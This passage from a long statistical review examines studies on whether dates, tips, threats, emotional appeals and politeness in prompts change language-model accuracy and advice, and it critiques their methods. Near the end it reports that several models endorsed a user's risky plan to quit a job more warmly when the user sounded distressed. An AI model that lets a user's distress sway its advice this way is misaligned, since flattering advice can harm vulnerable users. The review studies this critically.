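| Invented | 477 | 0.05 | 0.44 | −0.06 to 0.16 | Too small to matter |
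| Invented | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Real, but too small to matter |

The second and third rows are both nonsignificant, but only the third is evidence that the date has no important effect. The last row is significant, but it also supports the view that the date can be ignored. A reader who checked only whether p was below 0.05 would misinterpret the second and last rows.

Showing that an effect is small takes more runs than detecting a large one. If the month made no difference, a tester would need about 430 answers per month for an 80 percent chance of passing the equivalence test with this margin. That is roughly the size of Lynch's test and would have cost about $26.

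### What counts as a failed replication

Researchers disagree about what makes a replication fail. The most common rule is that a replication succeeds if it finds a significant effect in the same direction as the original, and by that rule the ChainForge attempt failed. Another rule is to check whether the two estimates are compatible. The difference between 0.34 and 0.27 is 0.07, with a standard error of 0.17, so by that rule the attempt agreed with Lynch. Statisticians have long warned that the difference between a significant result and a nonsignificant one may not itself be significant.

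Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, argue against counting successes and failures at all, because replications are almost never exact and so each has its own probability of success. Suppose 20 laboratories each repeat an experiment once and 10 succeed. Every version of the experiment might work half the time, or half the versions might always work and the other half never work. Either would explain the count, and adding more laboratories that each try once would not show which is true.

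They also consider what happens if all the replications share the same unplanned choices, such as the same translation of the materials. Let μ be the average success rate across all reasonable versions of the experiment, and let ρ, between 0 and 1, measure how much that rate varies from one version to another. The variance of the estimated rate after m replications is

μ(1 − μ)[1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m]

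As the number of replications m grows, the variance approaches μ(1 − μ)ρ instead of zero. If μ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate never falls below about 16 percentage points. Buzbas and Devezer conclude that such counts can't establish that psychology has a replication crisis.

That conclusion is too strong for priming. The evidence includes effect sizes as well as the number of successes, and the average effect in the independent replications was almost exactly zero. The criticism of yes-or-no verdicts is still useful for prompt tests, where such verdicts are easy to avoid. A tester can run every version of a test hundreds of times to measure how much the versions differ, and publish an estimate and an interval for each.

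### Why significant results exaggerate

The first result people hear about is usually statistically significant, so it is likely to be too large. Suppose a tip truly adds 1 percentage point to a model's accuracy and a test measures the effect with a standard error of 2 points. An estimate must then be at least 3.9 points (1.96 × 2) to be significant, which is about four times the true effect.

Only about 8 percent of such tests would reach significance. The estimates from those tests would have an average size of 4.8 points, and about one in 11 would have the wrong sign, so the tester would report that a helpful tip does harm. The winner's curse described earlier comes from picking the best of several wordings, but this exaggeration happens even when a tester tries only one. It disappears as power increases, because nearly every estimate, including the low ones, is then significant and gets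 reported.

A reader can check a published result by working out the smallest effect that would have been significant. With 80 answers per month, that is a d of about 0.31. If the true d were 0.1, any significant estimate would be at least three times too large. If the reported effect is only just above the minimum, a replication will probably find a smaller one.

This problem does not much affect Lynch's result, because his test could have detected a d as small as 0.13 and he measured 0.34.

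### Every date in 2024

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested far more dates and tasks. They added a line with "Current date:" and a date to the system prompt, and had nine open models answer the same questions for every day of 2024. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and GPT-OSS families and had between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

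The researchers reported the difference between each model's best and worst dates, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Benchmark | Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice, many subjects | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, graduate science | 3.80 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice, school science | 1.46 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 7.75 | 14.42 |
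| HumanEval | Short programs, checked by tests | 4.81 | 7.32 |

Scores for translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech also varied, by an average of 1.5 to 1.9 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date is an important and overlooked reason why evaluations of the same model give different results.

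These gaps sound large because they compare the best and worst of 366 dates. If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the best and worst would be about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 draws, 4.5 for 50, and 5.9 for 366. The standard deviation is a better measure of how much an ordinary change of date matters.

For the smaller Llama 3.1 model on MMLU, the researchers report a standard deviation across dates of 0.78 percent of the average accuracy. The average accuracy is about 67 percent, so the standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points. Two dates picked at random would usually differ by less than 1 point, although the best and worst dates differed by 2.1 points.

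#### Is it the date or just different words?

The multiple-choice results show that the text of the date affects answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the answers from next-token probabilities, without random sampling, so repeating a date gave identical results. But any change of wording seems to have the same effect. When they tried six versions of the system prompt with no date, such as "You are a helpful assistant.", accuracy varied by the same 0.78 percent. Changing the user's location in the prompt had an effect of similar size. Accuracy with no date fell within the range of the dated prompts.

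Most of the answers that changed had fairly low probabilities. The smaller Llama gave its chosen option an average probability of 42 percent on questions where its answer depended on the date, compared with 84 percent on questions where its answer never changed.

No date consistently raised or lowered scores across models. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51 percent of the time, about what chance would produce, and the same was true for one model on two benchmarks. Comparing each date with the others, which serve as placebo text, shows that the content of the date contributes little or nothing to accuracy.

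The question sets were probably small as well. Nearly all the gaps are multiples of 1/285 on MMLU and of 1/132 on GSM8K, which suggests that the researchers used 285 of MMLU's 14,042 questions and 132 of GSM8K's 1,319. If changing the date helps on some questions and hurts on others, the effects would largely cancel out on the full MMLU, and the standard deviation of 0.5 points would shrink to less than 0.1.

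The small question set also explains why the models' ranking changed when the date in the prompt moved by one day. Qwen3-Next led GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU when the date was June 26, 2024, and trailed it when the date was June 27. Without a date, the two models were 0.7 percentage points apart, or two questions out of 285.

#### The missing noise floor

For math, programming and translation, the models wrote full answers, and the researchers sampled tokens at each model's default temperature with a fixed seed. They confirmed that repeating a date gave identical text, took this as proof of zero run-to-run variation, and attributed all the differences to the date.

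The check shows only that the seed worked, because a fixed seed doesn't remove chance from a comparison between two different prompts. Running one date with 366 different seeds and measuring the gap between the best and worst results would give a proper noise floor.

Ordinary sampling could plausibly account for the average gaps on both GSM8K and HumanEval. Dividing the average GSM8K gap of 7.75 points by 5.9 gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points. On 132 questions, sampling alone would produce that standard deviation if two answers to the same question differed in correctness about 5 percent of the time. For HumanEval, 2 percent would be enough. When Zhou and colleagues reran 16 models on programming problems, results differed between runs about 2 to 17 percent of the time, depending on the model.

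The largest GSM8K gap, 14.4 points for GPT-OSS 120B, would require disagreement on about 16 percent of questions. That is a lot for a strong model on grade-school math, so something else, such as answers in the wrong format, may be involved.

Random sampling also weakens the evidence that asking for step-by-step reasoning makes a model more sensitive to the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared answers read from token probabilities with answers from randomly sampled reasoning. We would expect the sampled answers to vary more even if the date had no effect.

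They also report that the date matters more than technical causes of variation. The corresponding figures for the smaller Llama on MMLU were 0.61 percent for batch size, 0.52 for numerical precision and 0.48 for the type of graphics processor. But they tested only three processors and three precision settings, and a standard deviation calculated from three values can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The ranking of these causes is therefore uncertain.

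#### GPT-5.1 and the problem of real dates

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, whose provider adds the date to the prompt in text hidden from the user. They couldn't choose the date, so they ran the multiple-choice questions on seven consecutive days, from December 3 to 9, 2025. Scores varied by up to 4 points on GPQA, or about eight questions. They ran everything twice each day and got identical scores, so random sampling is an unlikely cause.

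With real dates, though, the researchers could not shuffle the conditions, so any other change by the provider could look like an effect of the date. Some evidence suggests that time itself matters. *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026) reports daily and weekly cycles in the model's average score on a physics question. Researchers sent a fixed version of GPT-4o the same question every three hours for about three months and collected ten answers each time. The date in a prompt doesn't change during the day, so it can't cause a daily cycle. However, the result comes from a single question.

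#### What this means for December

*Dating the Model* used different models from Lynch's test and measured accuracy instead of length, so it does not replicate that test. It does weaken the idea behind the December claim, because the correlation between accuracy and the day of the year had a median of 0.02 over 27 combinations of model and benchmark, with no common direction. However, this correlation is a crude test for a winter break, since a dip confined to December would barely affect it. Comparing the 31 dates in December with the other 335 would be a better test.

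To settle the original claim for a current model, a tester could ask for code for 200 different tasks, run each task with a system prompt dated in each of the 12 months, and measure the length and correctness of the answers. If the claim is true, December answers should be shorter than the average for the other months. An equivalence test could show that any difference is too small to matter. The tester would first have to check for hidden dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent Qwen3 an empty system prompt through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and the model still reported the correct date. Adding "It is May" to such a prompt may give the model two contradictory dates.

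A tester who isn't studying the date can leave it out or use the same one in every condition. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend doing this and publishing the date with the results.

### Dates that a question depends on

Companies put the date in prompts for a good reason. Anthropic says it does so to give the model up-to-date information. Without the date, a model has to guess the year from its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions typically give a year close to the end of their training data, which may be a year or two out of date. If a question depends on the date, it is a mistake to count a changed answer as prompt sensitivity.

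Testers therefore have to check that their questions do not depend on the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had GPT-OSS 120B classify nearly 29,000 benchmark items, and the model flagged none as date-dependent. The result is plausible for school science and algebra, but the check needs a positive control. The researchers could have mixed in questions that obviously depend on the date to see whether the model flagged them.

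A date that doesn't change the correct answer can still have a very large effect on a model's answers if the question is about time. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page and asked about the later period. In one example, the older version listed a hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one with the Boston Bruins. Each version carried the date of its last edit, which was enough to identify the newer one, and the date it was downloaded.

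The download dates should not matter, because downloading an old page doesn't update it. The researchers switched the dates so that the older version, instead of the newer one, had a download date matching the date in the question. Accuracy on 595 pages fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in all five open models. For the largest Qwen model it fell from 77.1 to 28.3 percent, mostly because the model gave the outdated answer. The effect also appeared on 128 other pages, and it persisted when the prompt told the models not to choose by download date.

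These losses are many times larger than the gap between the best and worst dates on the ordinary benchmarks, and their direction is consistent. The models probably treated the download date as evidence of which page was current. Newer models seem less susceptible, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages. Switching the download dates also affected the open models much less when those dates were far from the date in the question.

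## Reading the evidence on tips, threats and emotional appeals

The best-known research on emotional prompts is the EmotionPrompt study, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, which reports a gain of 115 percent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven sentences based on psychological theories of motivation, such as "This is very important to my career" and "Take pride in your work and give it your best," and added one at a time to the end of an ordinary prompt. They tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench.

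### Where the 115 percent comes from

The figure comes from BIG-Bench, where 0 equals random guessing and 100 equals a human expert. Li and colleagues added their sentences to prompts written by people and to prompts generated by a program called APE. The table gives average scores over the six models.

| Original prompt | Nothing added | Average of the eleven sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
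| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Generated by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The best sentence raised the score by 17 percent in the first row and 213 percent in the second, an average of 115 percent. Averaging percentage gains in the same way also reproduces the study's other main figure, a gain of 8.00 percent on Instruction Induction.

Picking the best of eleven sentences exaggerates the gain because of the winner's curse, described earlier. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the gain using the average sentence and got 4.42 percent on BIG-Bench and 2.58 percent across all the benchmarks. Their figures match the results for human-written prompts and exclude the APE prompts.

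Including the APE prompts would make the average emotional sentence look much better. It more than doubled their score, so averaging the two rows as Li and colleagues did would give a gain of 61 percent. But the APE prompts scored 2.39 without an emotional sentence, which is barely better than guessing, so even a small gain is a large percentage. Most of that gain came from ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT averaged 9.92 with an APE prompt and an emotional sentence, but 20.10 with the plain human-written prompt. The emotional sentences made up for only part of the loss from using a bad prompt, so a user would do better to start with a good one.

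The improvement was not quite consistent across all the models, although Li and colleagues wrote that it was. Even the best sentence lowered Flan-T5-Large's score on BIG-Bench from 4.66 to 4.00 when it followed a prompt that people had written. The average sentence was less consistent. On Instruction Induction without examples, it lowered the scores of three of the six models, including GPT-4, whose score fell from 80.75 to 78.96 percent.

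Some of the emotional sentences also contain instructions, which could help on their own. The best one on BIG-Bench combines a mention of the user's career with requests for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the main reasons. The plain career sentence was the best on Instruction Induction but did poorly on BIG-Bench.

The same paper tests truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Li and colleagues measured how many answers were true and how many were informative, since a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to answer. They report average gains of 19 percent for truth and 12 percent for information. These numbers match the results of choosing the best sentence for each model, separately for each measure. For Vicuna, an open model, the best sentence for truth was "Are you sure that's your final answer? It might be worth taking another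 look." It raised the share of true answers from 77 to 100 percent, but none of those answers was informative. Averaged over all eleven sentences and the three models tested, the share of informative answers fell from 42 to 37 percent.

When 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, they scored the answers to emotional prompts 10.9 percent higher on average. The number of raters makes this result look more precise than it is, because they all judged the same 30 pairs of answers. GPT-4 wrote only one answer per question for each kind of prompt, and a second set might have been rated differently.

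### What the 2024 replications could rule out

Vaugrante and colleagues also ran new tests in June 2024. They chose 750 tasks from five reasoning benchmarks, 150 from each, and checked them by hand because many benchmark questions have errors. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, all at temperature 0. Besides EmotionPrompt, they tested asking for step-by-step reasoning, telling the model that it is an expert, repeating the question, and adding a biography of a highly or poorly educated user.

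The EmotionPrompt condition used one of ten sentences, drawn at random for each task. It left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the task. Accuracy rose by an average of 1 percentage point, which was not significant (p = 0.74), and no model improved significantly on any benchmark. Step-by-step reasoning, expert roles and biographies made no significant difference overall either. Repeating the question significantly helped both Llama 3 models but none of the others, so the test could detect at least some effects.

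The table shows how small an effect the studies could have ruled out if the models got 80 percent of the tasks right. It treats the answers with and without the added text as separate samples, as an ordinary chi-squared test does.

| Comparison | Answers per condition | 95% interval around the measured effect | Effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models together | 4,500 | ± 1.7 points | 2.4 points |
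| One model, all tasks | 750 | ± 4.0 points | 5.8 points |
| One model, one benchmark | 150 | ± 9.1 points | 12.9 points |

For the models combined, the true gain from emotional sentences was therefore probably between about −0.7 and 2.7 percentage points. The replication is compatible with no effect and also with the recalculated gain of 2.58 percent, which would be about 2 points for a model that starts at 80 percent.

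The test provides much less evidence about any one model. The largest gain was 8.7 points, for the smaller Llama 3 on a set of common-sense questions. It was not statistically significant, but with only 150 tasks the true effect could have been anywhere from slightly negative to nearly 20 points.

A paired analysis would have ruled out more effect sizes without any new data, because every condition used the same 750 tasks. If an emotional sentence changed whether an answer was correct on 12 percent of tasks, the interval for one model would shrink from ±4.0 to about ±2.5 points. The replication also could not test the 115 percent figure directly, since a model that already gets 80 percent right can't double its score.

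### Tips and threats on five models

Meincke and colleagues tested tips and threats far more thoroughly than Vogel, who started the tipping claim with a test of five answers per condition. They compared eight prompt variations with a plain prompt on five models and two sets of questions, GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Of the 80 comparisons, 15 were statistically significant. If no variation had any effect, about 4 would be significant by chance.

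They concluded that threats and tips do not meaningfully improve performance. Their count of significant differences suggests something more specific.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, out of 8 | Engineering, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 |

The two Gemini models had 14 significant differences in 32 comparisons. The three OpenAI models had one in 48, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

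All eight variations in each test are compared with the same plain-prompt runs, so if those runs were unrepresentative by chance, several variations could differ significantly from them at once. But three of the four Gemini tests have four or more significant differences, and chance is unlikely to have produced such a cluster three times. Something about these prompts probably changed how the two Gemini models performed.

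The changes may have little to do with money or fear. At least three of the 15 changes come from the email that threatened to shut the model down, and the Gemini models replied to that email instead of answering the question. Those changes show that the email confused the models, but not how the models respond to threats.

Another of the 15 is Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain of nearly 10 points from the prompt about a mother's cancer treatment. This gain is too large to be chance, even as the best of 80 results. The prompt also includes the expert role, the request to do the task fully, a payment of a billion dollars and a predecessor who "was killed" for not checking its work. A tester could find out which part helped by running each one separately on new questions. Testing four parts and a plain prompt, with 25 runs on each of 100 questions, would take 12,500 answers, or $250 at 2 cents each.

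The study had no placebo text, so the other differences could come from adding a sentence, whatever it said. Zhang and colleagues found that made-up words alone raised a later Gemini model's score on GPQA Diamond.

The other comparisons on GPQA Diamond can rule out large effects but not small ones. The study's summary reports only one interval in full, for the career sentence, and it extends about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate. If the other intervals are similar, a variation could have a true effect of 2 points even if its measured effect were zero. An equivalence test with a margin of 3 points would succeed only if the measured effect were smaller than about 0.9 points.

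#### Swings on single questions

Meincke and colleagues call the swings of up to 36 points on single questions significant, but their summary does not describe the test.

Chance could produce changes of this size. If a model answered each question correctly half the time, whatever the prompt, the difference in its accuracy on a question between two batches of 25 runs would have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The largest difference among 198 questions would typically be about 40 points.

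Real models have accuracy close to 50 percent on only some questions, which makes the expected differences smaller. But the study made 7,920 comparisons on GPQA Diamond alone (eight variations × five models × 198 questions). With v = 0.12, as used earlier, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the largest difference would be nearly 40 points by chance. The largest reported swings are therefore no bigger than we would expect if none of the variations affected any question.

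The prompts may still have affected performance on some questions. Zhang and colleagues subtracted chance variation and still found changes on individual questions, even for GPT-5.5. Meincke and colleagues could check for this in their existing answers by calculating each question's gain from the first 12 runs of each prompt, then again from the other 13. Questions that gained in the first set should tend to gain in the second if the effects are real, but not if they are due to chance.

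### Emotional sentences in 2026

Zhao and colleagues found that a single emotional sentence rarely changed accuracy much. On grade-school math, they tested four models with a happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted or surprised sentence before each problem. Accuracy was between 93.9 and 95.0 percent without the sentence, and adding it changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +0.5 points. Moving the sentence to the middle or the end made little difference.

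Rewriting the whole problem in an emotional voice did more harm, lowering accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. But rewriting can easily make a math problem less clear, so this tests more than emotional tone. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely angry" instead of "I am angry", had only a small effect on medical questions. The effects were larger on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped there.

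They trained EmotionRL, their program for choosing an emotion for each question, on one set of questions and tested it on others, so its results don't come simply from picking the best emotions after seeing the scores. They report that it matched or beat the average score across emotions on all five benchmarks, and they conclude that different questions benefit from different emotions.

Beating the average emotion doesn't show that the choice of emotion should depend on the question, because always using the single best emotion would also beat the average. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 95.03 percent accuracy on the math problems across the six emotions, and always using the sad sentence would have given 95.42 percent. EmotionRL also had to choose an emotion every time, so it could not leave a question unchanged. To support their conclusion, Zhao and colleagues would need to find the best single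 emotion on the training questions, use it on every test question, and show that EmotionRL does better.

In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how adding anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement to factual questions changed accuracy. They describe all the changes as smaller than 2 percent, although one was slightly larger, a rise from 91 to 93 percent with encouragement written by people. They did no significance tests. Accuracy on questions with nothing added ranged from 89 to 93 percent in different parts of the experiment, though it should not depend on the emotion being tested. That 4-point range is twice the largest effect of emotion.

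Their study also used GPT-4o mini to write most of the emotional sentences, answer the questions and judge some of the results. The emotional sentences hardly changed the model's accuracy, but they greatly changed the tone of its feedback on other people's math solutions, arguments and poems. When asked which of two pieces of feedback on math was more positive, the model picked the one written after an encouraging sentence 73 percent of the time, and the one written after an insecure sentence only 27 percent. This difference is plausible because feedback has no single correct tone, and how the user speaks is a reasonable guide to which tone to use.

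#### Distress and the advice models give

The strongest effect of emotion in the 2026 studies is also on answers that can't be marked right or wrong. For *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user plans to make a risky decision. In one, an office worker who earns about $75 a month from essays and has six months of savings wants to quit the job and write full time.

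Each scenario had three versions:

- all the facts in one message
- the same facts spread over several messages in a neutral tone
- the same messages with distress added, such as "I can only breathe when I write."

The second version is a good placebo, since it controls for both the facts and the length of the conversation.

The researchers ran three scenarios six times on each of six models under three conditions (a single message, a neutral conversation and a distressed one), for 324 conversations in total. Another model, which was not given the condition, scored how strongly each answer endorsed the plan on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the neutral conversation and 31.5 for the distressed one. Distress added 12.9 points to the neutral score, with an interval from 6.1 to 19.7. The effect was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 22.6 points, and was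 13.2 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the plan slightly less when the user was distressed, but the change was not significant.

The scoring was more careful than in most of these studies. A judge model from a different company gave nearly the same result, and when two people scored 72 answers, their average scores ranked the answers much as the model's did. The researchers also found a serious error in their first data. A limit on answer length had cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to about 46 characters and left GPT-5.5's empty, which made both models seem unaffected by distress.

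The meaning of the score is less clear. It adds up eight items, each rated from 0 to 4, including "supportive tone" and "encouragement". The rise of 12.9 points equals about 4 of the 32 possible rating points, so a kind answer to a desperate person could produce it by scoring one step higher on four items, without recommending that they quit. The average for distressed users was still well below 50. Publishing the results for each item would show whether the models gave fewer warnings or only phrased them more warmly.

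Distress may also be a relevant feature, since a good adviser might respond differently to someone who says they can't hold on in their job. The interval understates the uncertainty about other decisions, because it treats repeated runs of a scenario as new scenarios. The test used only three scenarios, all built on the same pattern of weak evidence and overconfidence.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, studied people who wrote their own prompts. In a preregistered experiment, they asked managers in the United States to have GPT-4o write a public statement for a toy company with a safety problem. The participants then asked twice for improvements, in a tone that was neutral, praising, angry or blaming. Four raters who did not know the conditions scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.84 with a neutral tone, and it was significantly higher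 with praise (3.70) and anger (3.53). Blame averaged 3.32, which was not significantly different from neutral.

These effects are much larger than those on multiple-choice questions, but the participants' prompts may have differed in more than tone. A person who praises an answer might mention which parts were good, and an angry one might list what is wrong. The researchers adjusted for prompt length, which doesn't capture content. They also dropped 64 of the 200 participants for not following the instructions, and if that happened more in some conditions than others, the remaining groups may not be comparable. A tester could isolate the effect of tone by taking the neutral prompts that participants wrote, adding a fixed sentence of praise or anger to each, and running them again.

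### Polite and rude wording

Studies of politeness have produced conflicting results. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that rude prompts often made older models do worse, though the results for GPT-4 followed no clear order. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported the opposite for GPT-4o. Over ten runs of 50 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose steadily from very polite prompts to very rude ones, such as "Hey gofer, figure this out." When they repeated the test in February 2026 on four models, including GPT-4o, the pattern disappeared.

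| Tone | 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 |

The original gap of 4 points is two questions out of 50. Its p-value rounded to zero because the researchers compared ten runs on the same questions, which measures the difference on those 50 questions but gives little evidence about others. If two questions went from always wrong with polite wording to always right with rude wording, and nothing else changed, the interval for other questions of the same kind would run from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. ChatGPT also generated the questions and the answer key, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

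In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) also ran a larger test with 570 questions from MMLU, and added flattery and threats. Threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3. Dobariya and Kumar speculate that GPT-5-nano treats hostility as a safety problem, while Gemini 2.5 Flash thinks harder under pressure.

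Two months later, the same researchers tested the same four models on 570 questions chosen in the same way (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*). They used new wordings of similar length and told the models to reason step by step before answering. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a threat replaced the neutral wording.

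| Model | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The effect changed sign between the two tests for three of the four models. The tests differed in several ways, including the wording, the reasoning instruction and the neutral condition, which had no added sentence in the first test and a full sentence in the second. The large loss for GPT-5-nano may depend on one of these differences. Perhaps the model sometimes replied to the threat instead of giving a letter, which would be easy to check by counting the answers without a valid letter.

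The second test's main finding is that tone changes the length of answers much more than their accuracy. The length varied by up to 44 percent, which affects cost because users pay by the token. But the rude prompt included an instruction not to "give any extra text", and the neutral one included a request for "the single letter". Both are instructions about length, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of rudeness.

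Kumar and Dobariya also looked into why Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 3 points higher with the neutral prompt than with the rude one. The model got 25 questions wrong with the rude prompt that it got right with the neutral one. Since the net loss was 17 questions, it must have done the reverse on about 8. A split of 25 to 8 has a p-value of about 0.005. However, the neutral and rude prompts were the best and worst of seven tones, which can form 21 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.10.

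#### Why politeness might help one judge and hurt another

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, offer an explanation for such conflicting results. They asked eight models to rate, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the ratings with those of human experts. The prompts had five levels of politeness, with three wordings each, and identical rating instructions.

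Their idea is that tone makes a judge stricter or more lenient without making it any better at judging. Let Δ be the model's average rating with neutral wording minus the human average, and D the change in the model's average rating when the tone changes. The gap between the model and the human experts then changes by

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

If A is negative, the tone has moved the model closer to the humans, and agreement should rise. DeepSeek V4 Flash was more lenient than the human experts (Δ = 0.54). Both very rude and very polite wording made it stricter, and its agreement with the experts rose by about 0.05 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the experts had been more lenient than the model, the same change would have lowered agreement.

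Zhang and Li tested this by calculating A on half the queries and the change in agreement on the other half, so that the same chance fluctuations could not affect both. As predicted, the two were negatively correlated (−0.68, p = 0.019). Only DeepSeek showed a clear effect of tone, but the correlation across all the queries remained when DeepSeek was excluded.

The explanation suits tasks with a scale or a threshold. It is harder to apply to multiple-choice questions, where the model cannot be more or less strict, so it probably does not account for the conflicting results on MMLU.

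Testing three wordings per politeness level also showed that a single wording can easily mislead. For five of the eight models, results varied more between wordings within a level than between levels. One very polite wording cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement from 0.45 to 0.27, while the other two at that level had no such effect. A tester who used only that wording would have concluded that politeness harms the model's judgment.

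The effect of politeness may also depend on language. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, collected 22,500 answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and scored them on eight qualities, such as clarity and depth. Polite prompts scored up to 11 percent higher in English, while deferential prompts did best in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. Each style in each language had its own 100 prompts, balanced by topic, so differences between the questions may explain some of these results. Putting the same questions in all five styles would avoid this problem.

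### Which results cover models of 2026

Several of these papers are from 2026 but used older models. The table lists the newest models in each line of research.

| Claim | Newest models tested | Result for those models |
|---|---|---|
| Tips change accuracy | o4-mini | Little or no change |
| Threats change accuracy | GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direction depends on the test |
| An emotional sentence changes accuracy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mostly small changes |
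| Politeness changes a judge's ratings | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Little change, but a clear one for DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Distress makes advice more encouraging | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes, except for Claude Opus 4.8 |

Only the last two rows include models from 2026, and none of these studies tested whether a tip or a threat changes these models' accuracy. The claims about tips and threats, which started the discussion, therefore have the oldest evidence. Results for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether positive or negative, are a weak guide to current models.

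### The case that effects are real but specific

Someone who believes in these prompts can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that the effects exist in some models. If a threat helped one model, harmed another and did nothing to three others, the average over the five could be near zero. Companies train their models on different data and with different methods, so there is no reason to expect all the models to respond the same way.

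The evidence for this view is better than it was for hidden moderators in priming research. The significant differences in the Wharton study are concentrated in two related models. Repeating the question helped only the two Llama 3 models. Distress affected five of the six models, and a second judge found the same pattern.

The view can also explain any result after the fact, a weakness it shares with appeals to hidden moderators. When a threat lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points in one test and raised it slightly in another, a believer could say that the effect depends on the model, the wording and the answer format. That may be true, but an effect that disappears when the wording or format changes is of little use.

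As with replications, a significant effect in one model and a nonsignificant effect in another do not prove that the effects differ. Suppose a tip adds 3 points to one model's accuracy (p = 0.04) and 2 points to another's (p = 0.17). Only the first effect is significant at the 0.05 level, but the two are 1 point apart. A tester has to subtract one effect from the other and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

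Comparing the effects on two models takes more data than measuring the effect on one. If each model's effect has the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. With the earlier assumptions of v = 0.12, s = 5 points and 200 questions, detecting a 3-point effect on one model takes 12 runs per question, while detecting a 3-point difference between two models' effects takes about 27. With two models and two conditions, that makes 21,600 answers, or $432 at 2 cents each.

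A test that could confirm a specific effect would start with a prediction about a named model, such as "A threat lowers this version of GPT-5-nano's accuracy by at least 5 points when it answers with a single letter, and by less than 2 points when it reasons first." The tester would register the prediction, write several new threats with a matching neutral sentence for each, and use questions not used in the earlier results. The tester would also run the same test on a second model that is predicted to show no effect.

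The results would confirm the claim if the predicted effect appears on the new questions with most of the wordings, an equivalence test finds no meaningful effect in the second model, and the interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero. Independent researchers should then be able to reproduce the result with their own code. If the effect on the named model disappears on the new questions, the earlier result was probably due to chance or its particular wording. Any new condition proposed to explain the failure would need its own test.
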